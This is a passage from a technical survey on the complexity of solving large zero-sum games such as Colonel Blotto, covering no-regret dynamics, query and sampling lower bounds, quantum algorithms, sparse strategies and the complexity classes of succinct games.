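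On the payoff scale from 0 to 1, the gap halves and is at most (2 ln N + ½)/T. With 100 troops and 10 fields, about 1,200 rounds now suffice for ε = 0.05, compared with 23,000 for ordinary Hedge. The advantage grows as ε shrinks, and for ε = 0.001 the guarantee is about 59,000 rounds, compared with 58 million for ordinary Hedge. With 200 troops and 20 fields, 2,500 rounds suffice for ε = 0.05.

The fast rate requires both players to cooperate. Rakhlin and Sridharan also gave a version with adaptive learning rates that keeps regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against any other opponent. A fixed learning rate also requires the players to know the range of the payoffs. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement with a rate that adapts to the payoffs seen so far. Unequal learning rates also help when the players have very different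 numbers of actions and know this. With 10²⁷ actions on one side and 100 on the other, unequal rates about halve the number of rounds, according to the bounds in Tsuchiya's 2025 paper.

### A floor under the number of rounds

Optimistic Hedge can't avoid the factor ln N. Tsuchiya gave a game in which each player has one action that beats all the others by the same small margin. Starting from equal weights, both players take so long to concentrate on that action that their summed regret approaches 4 ln N. Fictitious play would find the action almost at once, so this example left open whether some other rule could do better than ln N / T in every game.

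*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, November 2026) proves that for every deterministic learning dynamic there is a game in which the gap of the average strategies is at least of order log N / T once T exceeds log₂ N. Optimistic Hedge matches this bound up to a constant factor, so no deterministic dynamic can have a better worst-case rate. A dynamic is deterministic if both players compute their next mixed strategies from the history without drawing random numbers. Hedge and optimistic Hedge qualify because they compute exact probabilities. The bound holds even if each player sees the opponent's strategies and payoffs. The earlier lower bound, by Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, was of order 1/T and did not depend on N.

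The proof runs the two algorithms and writes the payoff matrix while they play. It starts with a matrix of zeros. In each round, after the algorithms have chosen pₜ and qₜ, it adds a rank-one matrix, one whose rows are all multiples of a single row:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + ⅓(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)vₜᵀ.

The vector uₜ has one entry per row and vₜ has one per column. All entries are between −1 and 1, and every entry of u₀ is 1. The construction makes uₜ average to zero under each of the row player's strategies so far, p₁ to pₜ, and makes vₜ average to zero under each of the column player's, q₁ to qₜ. Terms added later therefore don't change any payoff the algorithms have already received, so the algorithms would make exactly the same choices if they played the finished matrix from the beginning.

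If each player has four actions and both algorithms start with even mixtures, u₁ and v₁ can both be (1, 1, −1, −1). Rows 1 and 2 of the matrix are then all zeros, and rows 3 and 4 are both (−2/3, −2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Every row earns 0 against the column player's even mixture, so the row player learns nothing about which rows are good. Row 1 guarantees him 0, but his even mixture earns −1/3 against column 1.

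In larger games the construction repeats this for k rounds. It keeps at least one row whose entry in u is 1 in every round, and at least one such column in v. That row has payoff 0 against every column, and that column limits each of the row player's k strategies to a payoff of −1/3. Together they form a pure equilibrium with value 0, so no mixing is needed and the algorithms' only difficulty is finding the right actions. Each of the k rounds adds 1/3 to the summed regret.

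The construction can't go on for long because the averages of uₜ have to be zero. If a player mixes evenly over the rows that still have a 1, about half of those rows must take other values to balance the rest. The number of surviving rows therefore roughly halves in each round, and after about log₂ N rounds none may be left. With 4.3 trillion actions per player, the construction lasts 36 rounds, and the gap after T ≥ 36 rounds is at least 6/T on the scale from 0 to 1. So for every deterministic dynamic, there is a game of this size in which the average strategies need at least 120 rounds to reach a gap of 0.05. Optimistic Hedge guarantees that gap within about 1,200 rounds.

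Tsuchiya obtained the final construction with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then revised it and verified the proofs. Whether the bound also holds for randomized algorithms is an open question, since the matrix would then depend on the random draws. The bound of order log N / T also covers only average strategies, and an algorithm may output a different pair, as the fastest methods in the matrix-vector model do.

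### What a better update rule can't change

A rule that reached Tsuchiya's floor would need about a tenth as many rounds as optimistic Hedge, but it would still update every weight in each round. With 4.3 trillion actions, 120 rounds take 5 × 10¹⁴ updates per player. With 10²⁷ actions, the floor is about 280 rounds, or 3 × 10²⁹ updates, which would take more than 9,000 years at 10¹⁸ updates a second. Optimistic Hedge also needs more memory than Hedge, because it stores the last round's payoffs as well as the totals.

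Hazan and Koren recall that, without a best-response oracle, the best possible running time for approximating the value of a game is proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. In *Sampling Equilibria* (2022), Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues call the need to maintain and sample from a distribution over all actions an "inherent computational barrier" of randomised multiplicative weights. They overcome it in Colonel Blotto and several other games by using the structure of the payoffs to draw actions without listing them.

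## How much of the payoff matrix must an algorithm read?

In every round, Hedge updates every weight, and fictitious play without an oracle reads a full row and a full column. An algorithm that can only look up single entries must read at least on the order of N of them, however it chooses which to read.

### A hidden row

If a matrix is 0 everywhere except in one hidden row of 1s, the value is 1, and the row player gets it only by always playing that row. If he plays it with probability x, the duality gap is 1 − x, so in any ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2 he plays it with probability above 1/2.

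Suppose the hidden row's position is random and an algorithm reads k entries. Every entry it reads is 0 until it hits the hidden row, and k look-ups touch at most k rows, so the chance of a hit is at most k/N. After a miss the algorithm can only guess, and its strategy can put more than half of the probability on at most one row. Its chance of success is therefore at most (k + 1)/N, and a success rate of 2/3 requires about 2N/3 look-ups, even if the algorithm makes random choices. At a billion look-ups a second, that takes 47 minutes with 4.3 trillion actions and more than 20 billion years with 10²⁷. The bound assumes that nothing is known about the payoffs beyond their range, so an algorithm that exploits a game's rules can escape it.

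Algorithms that make no random choices do far worse. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley and Savani, 2013) proves this with an adversary who fills in the matrix as the algorithm reads it. In each column, the adversary answers 0 to the first N/10 look-ups and 1 to any later ones. If the algorithm reads fewer than N²/20 entries, more than half of the columns have had fewer than N/10 look-ups, and the algorithm's column strategy gives at least one of these a probability below 2/N. The adversary then fills that column with zeros and puts a 1 in all the remaining unread entries. The column player could have lost nothing by always playing that column, but against the strategy the algorithm chose for her, a row player who mixes evenly over all rows gets at least 0.9 − 2/N. The duality gap is therefore about 0.9 or more, on a scale where no gap exceeds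 1. In Blotto with 100 troops and 10 fields, reading a twentieth of the matrix would take 29 million years.

If a game has a strict pure equilibrium, in which either player would do worse by switching to any other action, a deterministic algorithm can find it by reading order N entries, as *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (2023) recounts. The two hard games above have no such equilibrium, because one player is indifferent between all actions once the other plays the hidden row or column.

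### Drawing one action per round

Grigoriadis and Khachiyan showed in 1995 that a randomised algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time of order N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Clarkson, Hazan and Woodruff (2010), in *Sublinear Optimization for Machine Learning*, attribute the saving to sampling. The algorithm estimates a row's payoff against a mixed strategy by drawing one column from that strategy and reading the row's entry in that column, which on average equals the expected payoff.

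Hedge illustrates why such crude estimates are enough. In each round, both players draw one action from their current mixtures. The row player reads the column his opponent drew and adds its N entries to his totals, and the column player does the same with the row he drew. A round takes 2N look-ups instead of N². At the end, the algorithm returns the frequencies of the actions each player drew.

The gap of these frequencies, multiplied by the number of rounds T, is the sum of three terms. Two are the players' regrets against the actions their opponents drew, which Hedge's bound covers because it holds for any sequence of opposing actions. The third is the sum over rounds of the difference between what the row player's mixture earned against the drawn column and what the drawn row earned against the column player's mixture. Both payoffs have expected value pₜᵀAqₜ, so this term is zero in expectation.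 The expected gap is therefore at most √(2 ln N / T), the same guarantee as for Hedge with exact payoffs.

The totals also certify the result. His total for row i is T times that row's payoff against her frequencies, and her total for column j is T times that column's payoff against his. The exact duality gap is therefore his largest total minus her smallest, divided by T, and the algorithm can stop as soon as the gap falls to ε.

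In the Blotto game with 4.3 trillion actions, 23,000 rounds give an expected gap of at most 0.05. This requires reading about 2 × 10¹⁷ entries, or one in 90 million, which takes six years at a billion entries per second. At ε = 0.05, sampling requires fewer look-ups than reading the whole matrix only when each player has more than roughly 15,000 actions. Sampling also loses its advantage at very high accuracy. Fearnley and Savani proved that randomised algorithms need on the order of N² look-ups to find strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/(6N) by deviating.

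### Refinements of the sampling method

Clarkson and colleagues extended the method to linear classification, which seeks the direction that separates labelled examples by the widest margin. In the corresponding game, one player picks a direction x of length at most 1 and the other picks a distribution over the examples. A direction isn't a probability distribution, so the algorithm draws coordinate j with probability proportional to xⱼ² and divides that entry by xⱼ. The estimate can be very large when xⱼ is small, so the algorithm clips large values and replaces Hedge's exponential update with a quadratic one. With n examples and d features, it takes time of order (n + d)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible. The lower bound is for games in which one player picks a direction instead of a distribution, so it doesn't settle whether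 ordinary games need the factor 1/ε².

Later algorithms mostly help when ε is very small or the matrix has few large entries. *Coordinate Methods for Matrix Games* (Carmon, Jin and colleagues, 2020) compares running times on a dense matrix. Methods that compute exact payoffs in every round take time of order N²/ε. Variance reduction computes exact payoffs only occasionally and uses samples to estimate the changes in between, which takes N² + N^(3/2)/ε. The N² term is the time needed to read the matrix once, so variance reduction is faster than plain sampling only when ε is below about 1/√N. With 4.3 trillion actions, that means an ε below 0.0000005.

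Their own method reads a single entry per round instead of a row and a column, and favours large entries. If it can quickly draw entries in proportion to their size, its running time is of order N + (L/ε)², where L² is the largest sum of squared entries in any row or column. When a few entries dominate each row and column, L is close to 1 and the running time is little more than N. In Blotto the average payoff is 1/2, so L² is at least N/4 and the method has no advantage over sampling rows and columns.

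Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023), in *A Whole New Ball Game*, find a near-optimal strategy for one player, who has d actions against the opponent's n, in time of order n(d/ε)^(2/3) + nd + d/ε², where nd is again the size of the matrix. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem*, study the case where each look-up returns a payoff with random noise. The number of samples they need grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but it is proportional to the number of entries and its constant depends on the game. For moderate accuracy in a very large game, the 1995 bound is still the classical benchmark, and Bouland, Getachew and colleagues (2023) aim to improve on it in *Quantum Speedups for Zero-Sum Games via Improved Dynamic Gibbs Sampling*.

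### Asking for whole vectors

A matrix-vector query returns the vectors Aq and pᵀA instead of a single entry, and Hedge needs order (ln N)/ε² such queries. Around 2004, Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov independently found methods that need only order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Optimistic Hedge achieves the same rate.

Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, study linear classification with a margin of γ. An algorithm that can only read single rows and multiply the matrix by vectors on one side needs on the order of 1/γ² queries, which the perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, achieves. If the algorithm can multiply on both sides, on the order of 1/γ queries are enough.

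The order 1/ε query count stood for two decades, and there were reasons to think it couldn't be improved. No-regret play can't bring average regret below order 1/T after T rounds, and Nesterov's smoothing approach needs order 1/ε queries for general functions. A wider class of problems, which includes games as a special case, also needs order 1/ε queries in general. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026; first released in 2025) reduced the count for games to order ε^(−8/9). Its method avoids the earlier limits because the payoffs come from one fixed matrix, which an algorithm can gradually learn.

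### Steps that solve and steps that learn

The method is simplest when both players choose points in a ball, the squares of the matrix entries sum to at most 1, and a known extra term in the payoff keeps the game from being trivial. Nemirovski's method, mirror prox, makes a trial move, requests the payoffs there, and then uses them to move again from the starting point. Its steps must be short because the payoffs may change sharply as the strategies change.

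Karmarkar and colleagues make the steps longer by a factor of 1/s, for some s below 1, and test each one. If the payoffs changed little relative to the distance moved, the step is sound, and about s/ε sound steps solve the game. If the test fails, the algorithm can use the strategies it has just visited to compute unit vectors u and v for which c = uᵀAv is at least about s. These vectors identify a large component of the matrix, although the failed step brings the players no closer to equilibrium. The algorithm stores the rank-one matrix c·uvᵀ and subtracts it from the unknown part of A. It can then compute that component's contribution to the payoffs without a query.

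Each subtraction lowers the sum of squares of the unknown part by exactly c², so by about s² or more. The sum was at most 1 at the start, so the test can fail only about 1/s² times. Altogether the algorithm takes about

s/ε + 1/s²

steps, with a constant number of queries in each. The two terms are equal at s = ε^(1/3), where both are ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001 that means about 100 sound steps and 100 learning steps, compared with 1,000 steps of ordinary mirror prox, if we ignore constants.

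In an ordinary game, the entries are only bounded individually, so their squares can add up to N². Karmarkar and colleagues therefore weight each squared entry by pᵢqⱼ, the probability that the current strategies pick it, which keeps the sum at most 1 for any N. These weights are reliable only while every probability stays within a constant factor of its current value, so the algorithm solves a series of subproblems, each with a penalty for moving away from the current strategies. It uses bisection search to set the penalty just high enough to keep the solution nearby.

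The version with ε^(−8/9) queries must solve about ε^(−2/3) subproblems, and it learns the matrix from scratch for each one. Reusing what it has learned is difficult because the weights change whenever the strategies move. In their second paper, Karmarkar and colleagues store approximations to the changes in the weighted matrix between earlier positions and add up a small number of them to approximate the current weighted matrix. They also use a new outer loop that limits how much the subproblems can change in total. A subproblem then needs only a logarithmic number of queries on average, and the total falls to about ε^(−2/3).

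| ε | Mirror prox (2004), 1/ε | ε^(−8/9) (2025) | ε^(−2/3) (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 464 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 215,000 | 10,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which could outweigh the difference at moderate accuracy.

### Why the count can't fall much further

Kornowski and Shamir first proved that deterministic algorithms need order ε^(−2/5) queries, and later raised the bound to ε^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Equivalently, an algorithm's output after k queries can still be off by order k^(−3/2), again up to logarithmic factors. The later bound holds when the numbers of actions are polynomially large in 1/ε. Their adversary, like Tsuchiya's in the previous section, builds the matrix by adding rank-one terms that leave earlier answers unchanged.

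Such an adversary has to simulate the algorithm to predict its queries, which it can't do if the algorithm makes random choices. Wu and Fang (2026), in *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games*, instead fix a random matrix in advance, with independent Gaussian entries. However the algorithm picks its queries, enough of the matrix stays random that the algorithm can't reliably estimate the smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. An algorithm that solved games with far fewer than ε^(−2/3) queries could be converted into one that estimates this value reliably. Randomisation therefore can't improve the exponent, provided each player has at least about ε^(−2/3) actions. Colombo, an AI research system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all of the research for the paper.

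These bounds don't show how the number of queries grows with N when ε is fixed. Tsuchiya showed that deterministic algorithms then need order log N queries. This holds even if the algorithm returns something other than an average, because his adversary can treat the final output as one more round of play. With 4.3 trillion actions, 35 queries can leave a gap of 1/6 on the scale from 0 to 1. Finding an exact equilibrium takes order N queries. N are enough, since they reveal the whole matrix one column at a time, and Hadiji and colleagues proved in *Towards Characterizing the First Order Query Complexity of Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2023) that N/2 − 1 are necessary.

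The same paper shows that query counts can be misleading, because one query is enough to recover the entire matrix if its entries come from a known countable set. In Blotto with 10 fields, every payoff is a multiple of 1/20, so there are 21 possible values. If the column player's probabilities shrink by a factor of 21 from each column to the next, the base-21 digits of a row's expected payoff encode that row's entries. But with 4.3 trillion columns, each expected payoff would need trillions of digits. The lower bounds rule out this trick by using matrices with arbitrary real entries.

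### What fewer queries don't save

Karmarkar and colleagues state that their results bring no immediate gain in running time, memory or parallel speed. Every query still involves all N actions of each player. The algorithm must also store what it learns. One rank-one component of the Blotto matrix with 100 troops consists of two 34-terabyte vectors, so a hundred components would fill almost 7 petabytes.

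If an algorithm can only look up individual entries, each query requires reading the whole matrix, as it does for Hedge. For ε = 0.01, 22 queries would read about 4 × 10²⁶ entries, whereas sampling one action per round reads about 5 × 10¹⁸. The method with the fewest queries therefore needs some 80 million times as many look-ups as sampling. It is preferable only when some other procedure, such as a formula for expected payoffs, can compute the matrix-vector products quickly.

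### Quantum look-ups

A quantum computer can look up many entries in superposition, which reduces the dependence on N to √N. *Quantum algorithms for zero-sum games* (van Apeldoorn and Gilyén, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium in time of order √N/ε³, or √S/ε^3.5 if the matrix is sparse, where S measures the sparsity. Bouland and colleagues improved the first bound to √N/ε^2.5 + 1/ε³. *Logarithmic-Regret Quantum Learning Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games* (Gao, Ji and colleagues, 2023) removes the 1/ε³ term by building on optimistic multiplicative weights.

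These algorithms use sampled Hedge, which needs only one draw per player in each round. A row's total after t rounds is the sum of t entries, one for each column drawn so far, so the algorithm can compute any total on demand without storing all N. A quantum procedure called Gibbs sampling then draws a row with the right probability in about √N steps instead of N. The output is an ordinary list of actions and probabilities that a classical computer can use.

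No quantum algorithm can improve on order √N look-ups, because solving the hidden-row game means finding one marked row among N, and quantum search is known to need that many. This lower bound doesn't settle how the number of look-ups must depend on ε.

In the Blotto game with 100 troops and ε = 0.05, the quantum algorithm's √N/ε^2.5 is roughly 4 billion steps and the classical N/ε² is about 2 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 200 troops, the quantum algorithm needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps. Taking the square root of N halves its number of bits, from 90 to 45 in the 200-troop game, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of an action's name.

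### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where log N is the whole bound. Each player has N actions. The two matrix-vector rows count queries, each of which returns N numbers per player.

| Access to the payoffs | Upper bound | Lower bound | Dependence on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entries, deterministic | N² | N² for any constant gap below 1 | quadratic |
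| Single entries, randomised | N/ε² | N; N² when ε is about 1/N | linear |
| Matrix-vector queries, deterministic | ε^(−2/3) | ε^(−2/3); log N at constant ε | logarithmic factors in the count, linear in the length of each answer |
| Matrix-vector queries, randomised | ε^(−2/3) | ε^(−2/3) | same |
| Quantum look-ups of entries | √N/ε^2.5 | √N | square root |

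## If near-optimal strategies are short, why are they hard to find?

A hidden row among 4.3 trillion can be identified with 42 bits, but finding it takes trillions of look-ups. Every large zero-sum game also has near-optimal strategies with short descriptions. Ingo Althöfer, in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), and Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994), independently proved that each player has a strategy within ε of optimal that picks at random from a list of about ln N / (2ε²) actions, where N is the number of the opponent's actions. In Colonel Blotto with 100 troops and 10 fields, the list for ε = 0.05 contains about 5,800 of the 4.3 trillion allocations. It fits in 31 kilobytes, whereas storing a probability for every allocation would take 34 terabytes.

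### The proof by sampling

Suppose the row player had an optimal strategy, which earns at least the value v against every column. He draws k rows from it, independently and with repeats allowed, and from then on picks a row from this list with equal probabilities. Against any one column, his expected payoff is the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with a mean of at least v. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that such an average falls short of its mean by ε or more is at most

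e^(−2kε²).

If k is larger than ln N / (2ε²), this probability is less than 1/N. There are N columns, so the expected number of columns against which the list earns v − ε or less is below 1. Since the number is always whole, it must be 0 for at least one list. The same argument gives a list for the column player, and when both players use their lists the duality gap is at most 2ε.

Drawing from an optimal strategy makes it easy to get a good list. With twice as many draws, the chance that the list fails is at most 1/N. But the proof starts from an optimal strategy, so it doesn't help find one.

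Exactly optimal strategies can be far longer. In the identity-matrix game, where the row player earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, the column player's only optimal strategy mixes evenly over all N columns. If she tolerates an error of 0.05, 20 columns are enough.

Althöfer also showed that a list can't in general be shorter than order log N. Suppose the row player names a number from 1 to m, the column player names a set containing half of these numbers, and he earns 1 if his number is outside her set. An even mixture over all m numbers earns him 1/2. If he uses only m/2 of them, she can name a set that contains them all, and he earns nothing. Since she has N < 2^m sets, he needs more than (log₂ N)/2 actions to guarantee a positive payoff.

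Lipton recalls in *when min max is wrong* (2009) that he and Young needed to write down exponentially large strategies for a problem in complexity theory, and had no interest in game theory at the time. In one of their games, one player picks a small circuit, the other picks an input of n bits, and the circuit has to answer a fixed yes-or-no question about the input. Suppose every circuit that is always right has size at least 27n times some size s. Lipton and Young proved that, for large enough n, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong.

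### Trying every list

Since a good short list of actions exists, an algorithm could find one by trying every list of that length. *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) extended the sampling argument to general-sum games, with lists of 12 ln N / ε² actions. For a fixed ε, searching all pairs of lists takes N^(O(log N)) time. This search was the first algorithm for approximate equilibria of such games that is faster than exponential in N.

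For zero-sum games with a written-out matrix, linear programming is much faster than this search. For Blotto with 100 troops, the search is infeasible because there are about 10^54,000 lists of 5,800 allocations. Even checking one list, which means finding the opposing action that does best against it, takes about nine months at a billion matrix lookups a second.

In Freund and Schapire's variant of Hedge, the column player's best responses already form a good list, but the row player has to keep a weight for each of his actions. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* derives a similar algorithm for an explicit matrix.

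Finding the best strategy with at most k actions is a different problem, and it is hard even for games of moderate size. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2025) shows that the best set of actions can change drastically when k increases, so an algorithm can't safely extend a good short list one action at a time. The small-support theorem avoids this difficulty because it allows a longer list than necessary.

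### Payoffs computed by a program

The lower bounds on look-ups apply to algorithms that learn about the game only by reading entries. In a succinct game, the algorithm also has the program that computes the entries, and might use it to find the good rows. A short proof shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every succinct game unless P = NP.

A logical formula with n true-or-false variables defines a game. The row player assigns true or false to each variable and earns 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. The column player's choice has no effect. The value of the game is therefore 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does, so any estimate of the value with an error below 1/2 decides whether the formula is satisfiable. This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can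 check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every question in NP.

This is the hidden-row game again, with a formula in place of a secret position. An optimal strategy is a single n-bit action that the row player can write down and check immediately once he has it, so the only difficulty is finding it.

Knowing the value doesn't make the search easier. Suppose each player names an assignment, an assignment that satisfies the formula beats one that doesn't, and all other cases are ties. The game is symmetric, so its value is 1/2 for every formula, as in Blotto. But if the formula is satisfiable, a strategy within 0.05 of optimal must name a satisfying assignment at least 90% of the time, because otherwise it would earn less than 0.45 against an opponent who always names one.

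Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still describes P ≠ NP itself as a conjecture.

NP-hardness also doesn't mean that an algorithm must try all 2ⁿ assignments. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) describes a new algorithm from OpenAI for formulas with three variables per clause. When the number of clauses is proportional to n, the algorithm runs in time 2^O(n/√(log n)). This refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which complexity theorists had based many lower bounds. In the corresponding game, the running time grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of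 rows, but still faster than any polynomial in n.

### The exact value

Computing the exact value of a succinct game is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of the input. Later authors credit this result to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), who studied such games in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. Completeness means that the problem is in EXP and that every other problem in EXP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so computing the exact value has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

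A proof in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) shows where the difficulty comes from. It builds a game from a circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs and m wires. One player, the claimant, names a wire and claims it carries a 1 or a 0, and the other player chooses a check. An honest claimant picks a wire at random and gives its true value.

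Each check compares how often the claimant makes different claims. If an AND gate has inputs u and v and output w, in one check he loses 1 when he claims that w carries a 1 and wins 1 when he claims that u does, so he loses on average if he claims a 1 for w more often than for u. Similar checks cover the other gates, the inputs and the final output, and others force him to name all wires equally often. If the circuit outputs 1, the honest strategy never loses on average, so the value is at least 0. If it outputs 0, every strategy fails some check, so the value is negative.

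A computation that takes exponential time corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many wires, laid out so regularly that a short program can compute any payoff in this game. But the claimant can name each of the m wires with probability 1/m, so he loses at most 1/m on average from a false claim about one wire. If the circuit outputs 0, the value of the game is therefore between −1/m and 0. Because m is exponentially large, an estimate with an error of 0.05 is too coarse to distinguish this from a value of 0.

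### Two provers before one judge

Allowing an additive error makes the problem much easier because of the small-support theorem. The relevant complexity class is S₂ᵖ, or symmetric polynomial time, which Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced in the 1990s. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, explain it as a contest before a judge.

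In the complexity class S₂ᵖ, two provers with unlimited computing power each send one polynomial-length message to a polynomial-time judge. The yes-prover argues that the answer to a question is yes, and the no-prover argues that it is no. The question belongs to S₂ᵖ if the prover who is right always has a message that wins, whatever the other sends. For satisfiability, the yes-prover can send a satisfying assignment and the judge can ignore the no-prover, but for games the judge needs both messages.

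Suppose we want to decide whether the value of a game is above some threshold u, given a promise that the value differs from u by at least 0.05. The yes-prover sends a list of rows and the no-prover sends a list of columns. The judge computes the average payoff over all pairs of entries and answers yes if it is above u. With two lists of about 5,800 Blotto allocations, the judge has to compute 34 million payoffs, which takes a fraction of a second.

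If the value is at least u + 0.05, then by the small-support theorem some short list of rows earns more than u against every column, and therefore against any list of columns, so the yes-prover wins. If the value is at most u − 0.05, the no-prover wins in the same way, with a short list of columns that keeps every row below u. The provers have to send lists rather than single actions because in a game like rock-paper-scissors every action loses to another. The promise is also necessary, because when the value is very close to u, there may be no winning list for either prover. The problem therefore belongs to promise-S₂ᵖ, the version of the class in which the judge has to be right only when the promise holds.

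Conversely, any question in S₂ᵖ can be turned into a succinct game. The rows are the yes-prover's possible messages, the columns are the no-prover's, and the payoff is 1 if the judge would answer yes and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is yes, some row is all 1s, so the value is 1; if it is no, some column is all 0s, so the value is 0. Fortnow and colleagues conclude that approximating the value of a succinct game is complete for promise-S₂ᵖ. As far as they knew, it was the first natural problem shown to be complete for this class.

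Finding near-optimal strategies is at least as hard as estimating the value. If an algorithm returns a list within ε of optimal for each player, the average payoff between the two lists is within ε of the value.

The argument can fail in games with many rounds and hidden information. An action in such a game is a complete plan, which can be exponentially long. The number of plans N can then be so large that even ln N is exponential, and the lists are no longer short. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) reports that for games with polynomially many rounds and players who remember everything they have seen, approximating the value is as hard as any problem in EXP. For games without hidden information, the corresponding class is PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

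### Finding the lists with an NP oracle

Fortnow and colleagues also showed that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can find near-optimal lists for both players in time polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/ε. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers any question of the form "is there a string that passes this polynomial-time test?"

The algorithm simulates Hedge for the row player against a column player who chooses a nearly best response in every round. Like the quantum algorithms, it stores only the names of the columns played so far and computes a row's weight from them when needed.

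To find her next column, the algorithm first draws a sample of rows from his current mixture. It rounds the weights to whole numbers and considers all pairs (i, r) in which r is a whole number between 1 and the weight of row i. A row with weight 300 appears in three times as many pairs as a row with weight 100, so a uniformly random pair contains each row with probability proportional to its rounded weight. Testing whether a pair is valid takes polynomial time, and Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank proved in 2000 that an algorithm with an NP oracle can sample uniformly from the strings that pass such a test.

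By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of polynomial size is enough to estimate every column's payoff at once. The algorithm asks the oracle whether any column's average payoff against the sample reaches a given value, and varies that value to find the highest average. It then finds a column with that average by repeatedly halving the range of column names and asking which half contains one. With 4.3 trillion columns, the halving takes about 42 questions.

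After on the order of ln N / ε² rounds, the columns she has played form her list. The algorithm builds his list by repeatedly picking one of the rounds at random and drawing a row from his mixture in that round. Finally, it uses the oracle to check whether any column does too well against his list or any row does too well against hers. If so, the sample was unlucky, and the algorithm reports failure instead of returning a wrong answer. This happens only with small probability.

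A best-response oracle could do the halving search and the final test, because both only require a best response to a listed strategy, but it couldn't replace the sampling step. His mixture covers all N rows, and an oracle that returns only the best row provides no way to draw the others in the right proportions. The quantum algorithms do this by Gibbs sampling, which takes about √N steps per draw. Hazan and Koren proved that an algorithm that uses best responses without this kind of sampling needs time that grows as a power of N.

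If P equaled NP, an ordinary program could answer the oracle queries in polynomial time, and the algorithm would find near-optimal strategies for every succinct game. Computing the exact value would still take exponential time in the worst case.

Nobody has found a deterministic version of the algorithm. Fortnow and colleagues showed that one would imply that some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle has no polynomial-size circuits. Most researchers believe this but are far from proving it. For problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with an NP oracle, the best known lower bound on circuit size is of order n√(log n), and Chukhin and colleagues note that nobody had proved anything better than a linear bound before 2026.

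### Very small values

An estimate with an additive error of 0.05 is useless when the value is tiny. The identity-matrix game with 4.3 trillion actions has a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so an estimate of 0 is well within that error. One could instead ask for an estimate within a constant factor, say between half and twice the value. Such an estimate must be 0 when the value is 0 and positive otherwise, so it shows whether the row player can guarantee a positive payoff.

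Suppose the column player picks a question y, the row player picks an n-bit answer z, and the row player earns 1 if a polynomial-time test accepts z as an answer to y, and 0 otherwise. If every question has an accepted answer, the row player can guess at random and earn at least 2⁻ⁿ on average against any question. If some question has no accepted answer, the column player can pick it, so the value of the game is 0. Estimating the value within a constant factor is therefore enough to decide whether every question has an accepted answer. Problems of this form make up the class Π₂ᵖ, which complexity theorists believe is harder than NP.

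| What to compute for a succinct game | Complexity | Polynomial time if P = NP? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | EXP-complete | No |
| Value within an additive error ε | promise-S₂ᵖ-complete | Yes |
| Value within a constant factor | Π₂ᵖ-hard, solvable in polynomial memory | Not known |

The polynomial-memory method in the last row scales up a parallel algorithm that Luby and Nisan published in 1993.

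### What completeness implies about a single game

These results rule out a polynomial-time method that works for every game whose payoffs are given by a program. The result for exact solutions is unconditional, while the one for approximate solutions assumes P ≠ NP. They don't imply that any particular game is hard, because a single game has a fixed answer that could be built into an algorithm.

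Complexity theory can study a growing family of games, such as Blotto for every number of troops and fields. Proving a family hard requires encoding hard problems in its rules. The row player's formula game allows this because its payoff program contains the formula. Blotto's program always makes the same field-by-field comparison, so it has no place for a formula. The variant from the first section in which an arbitrary circuit sets the payoffs can contain a formula, and only that variant is EXP-complete.

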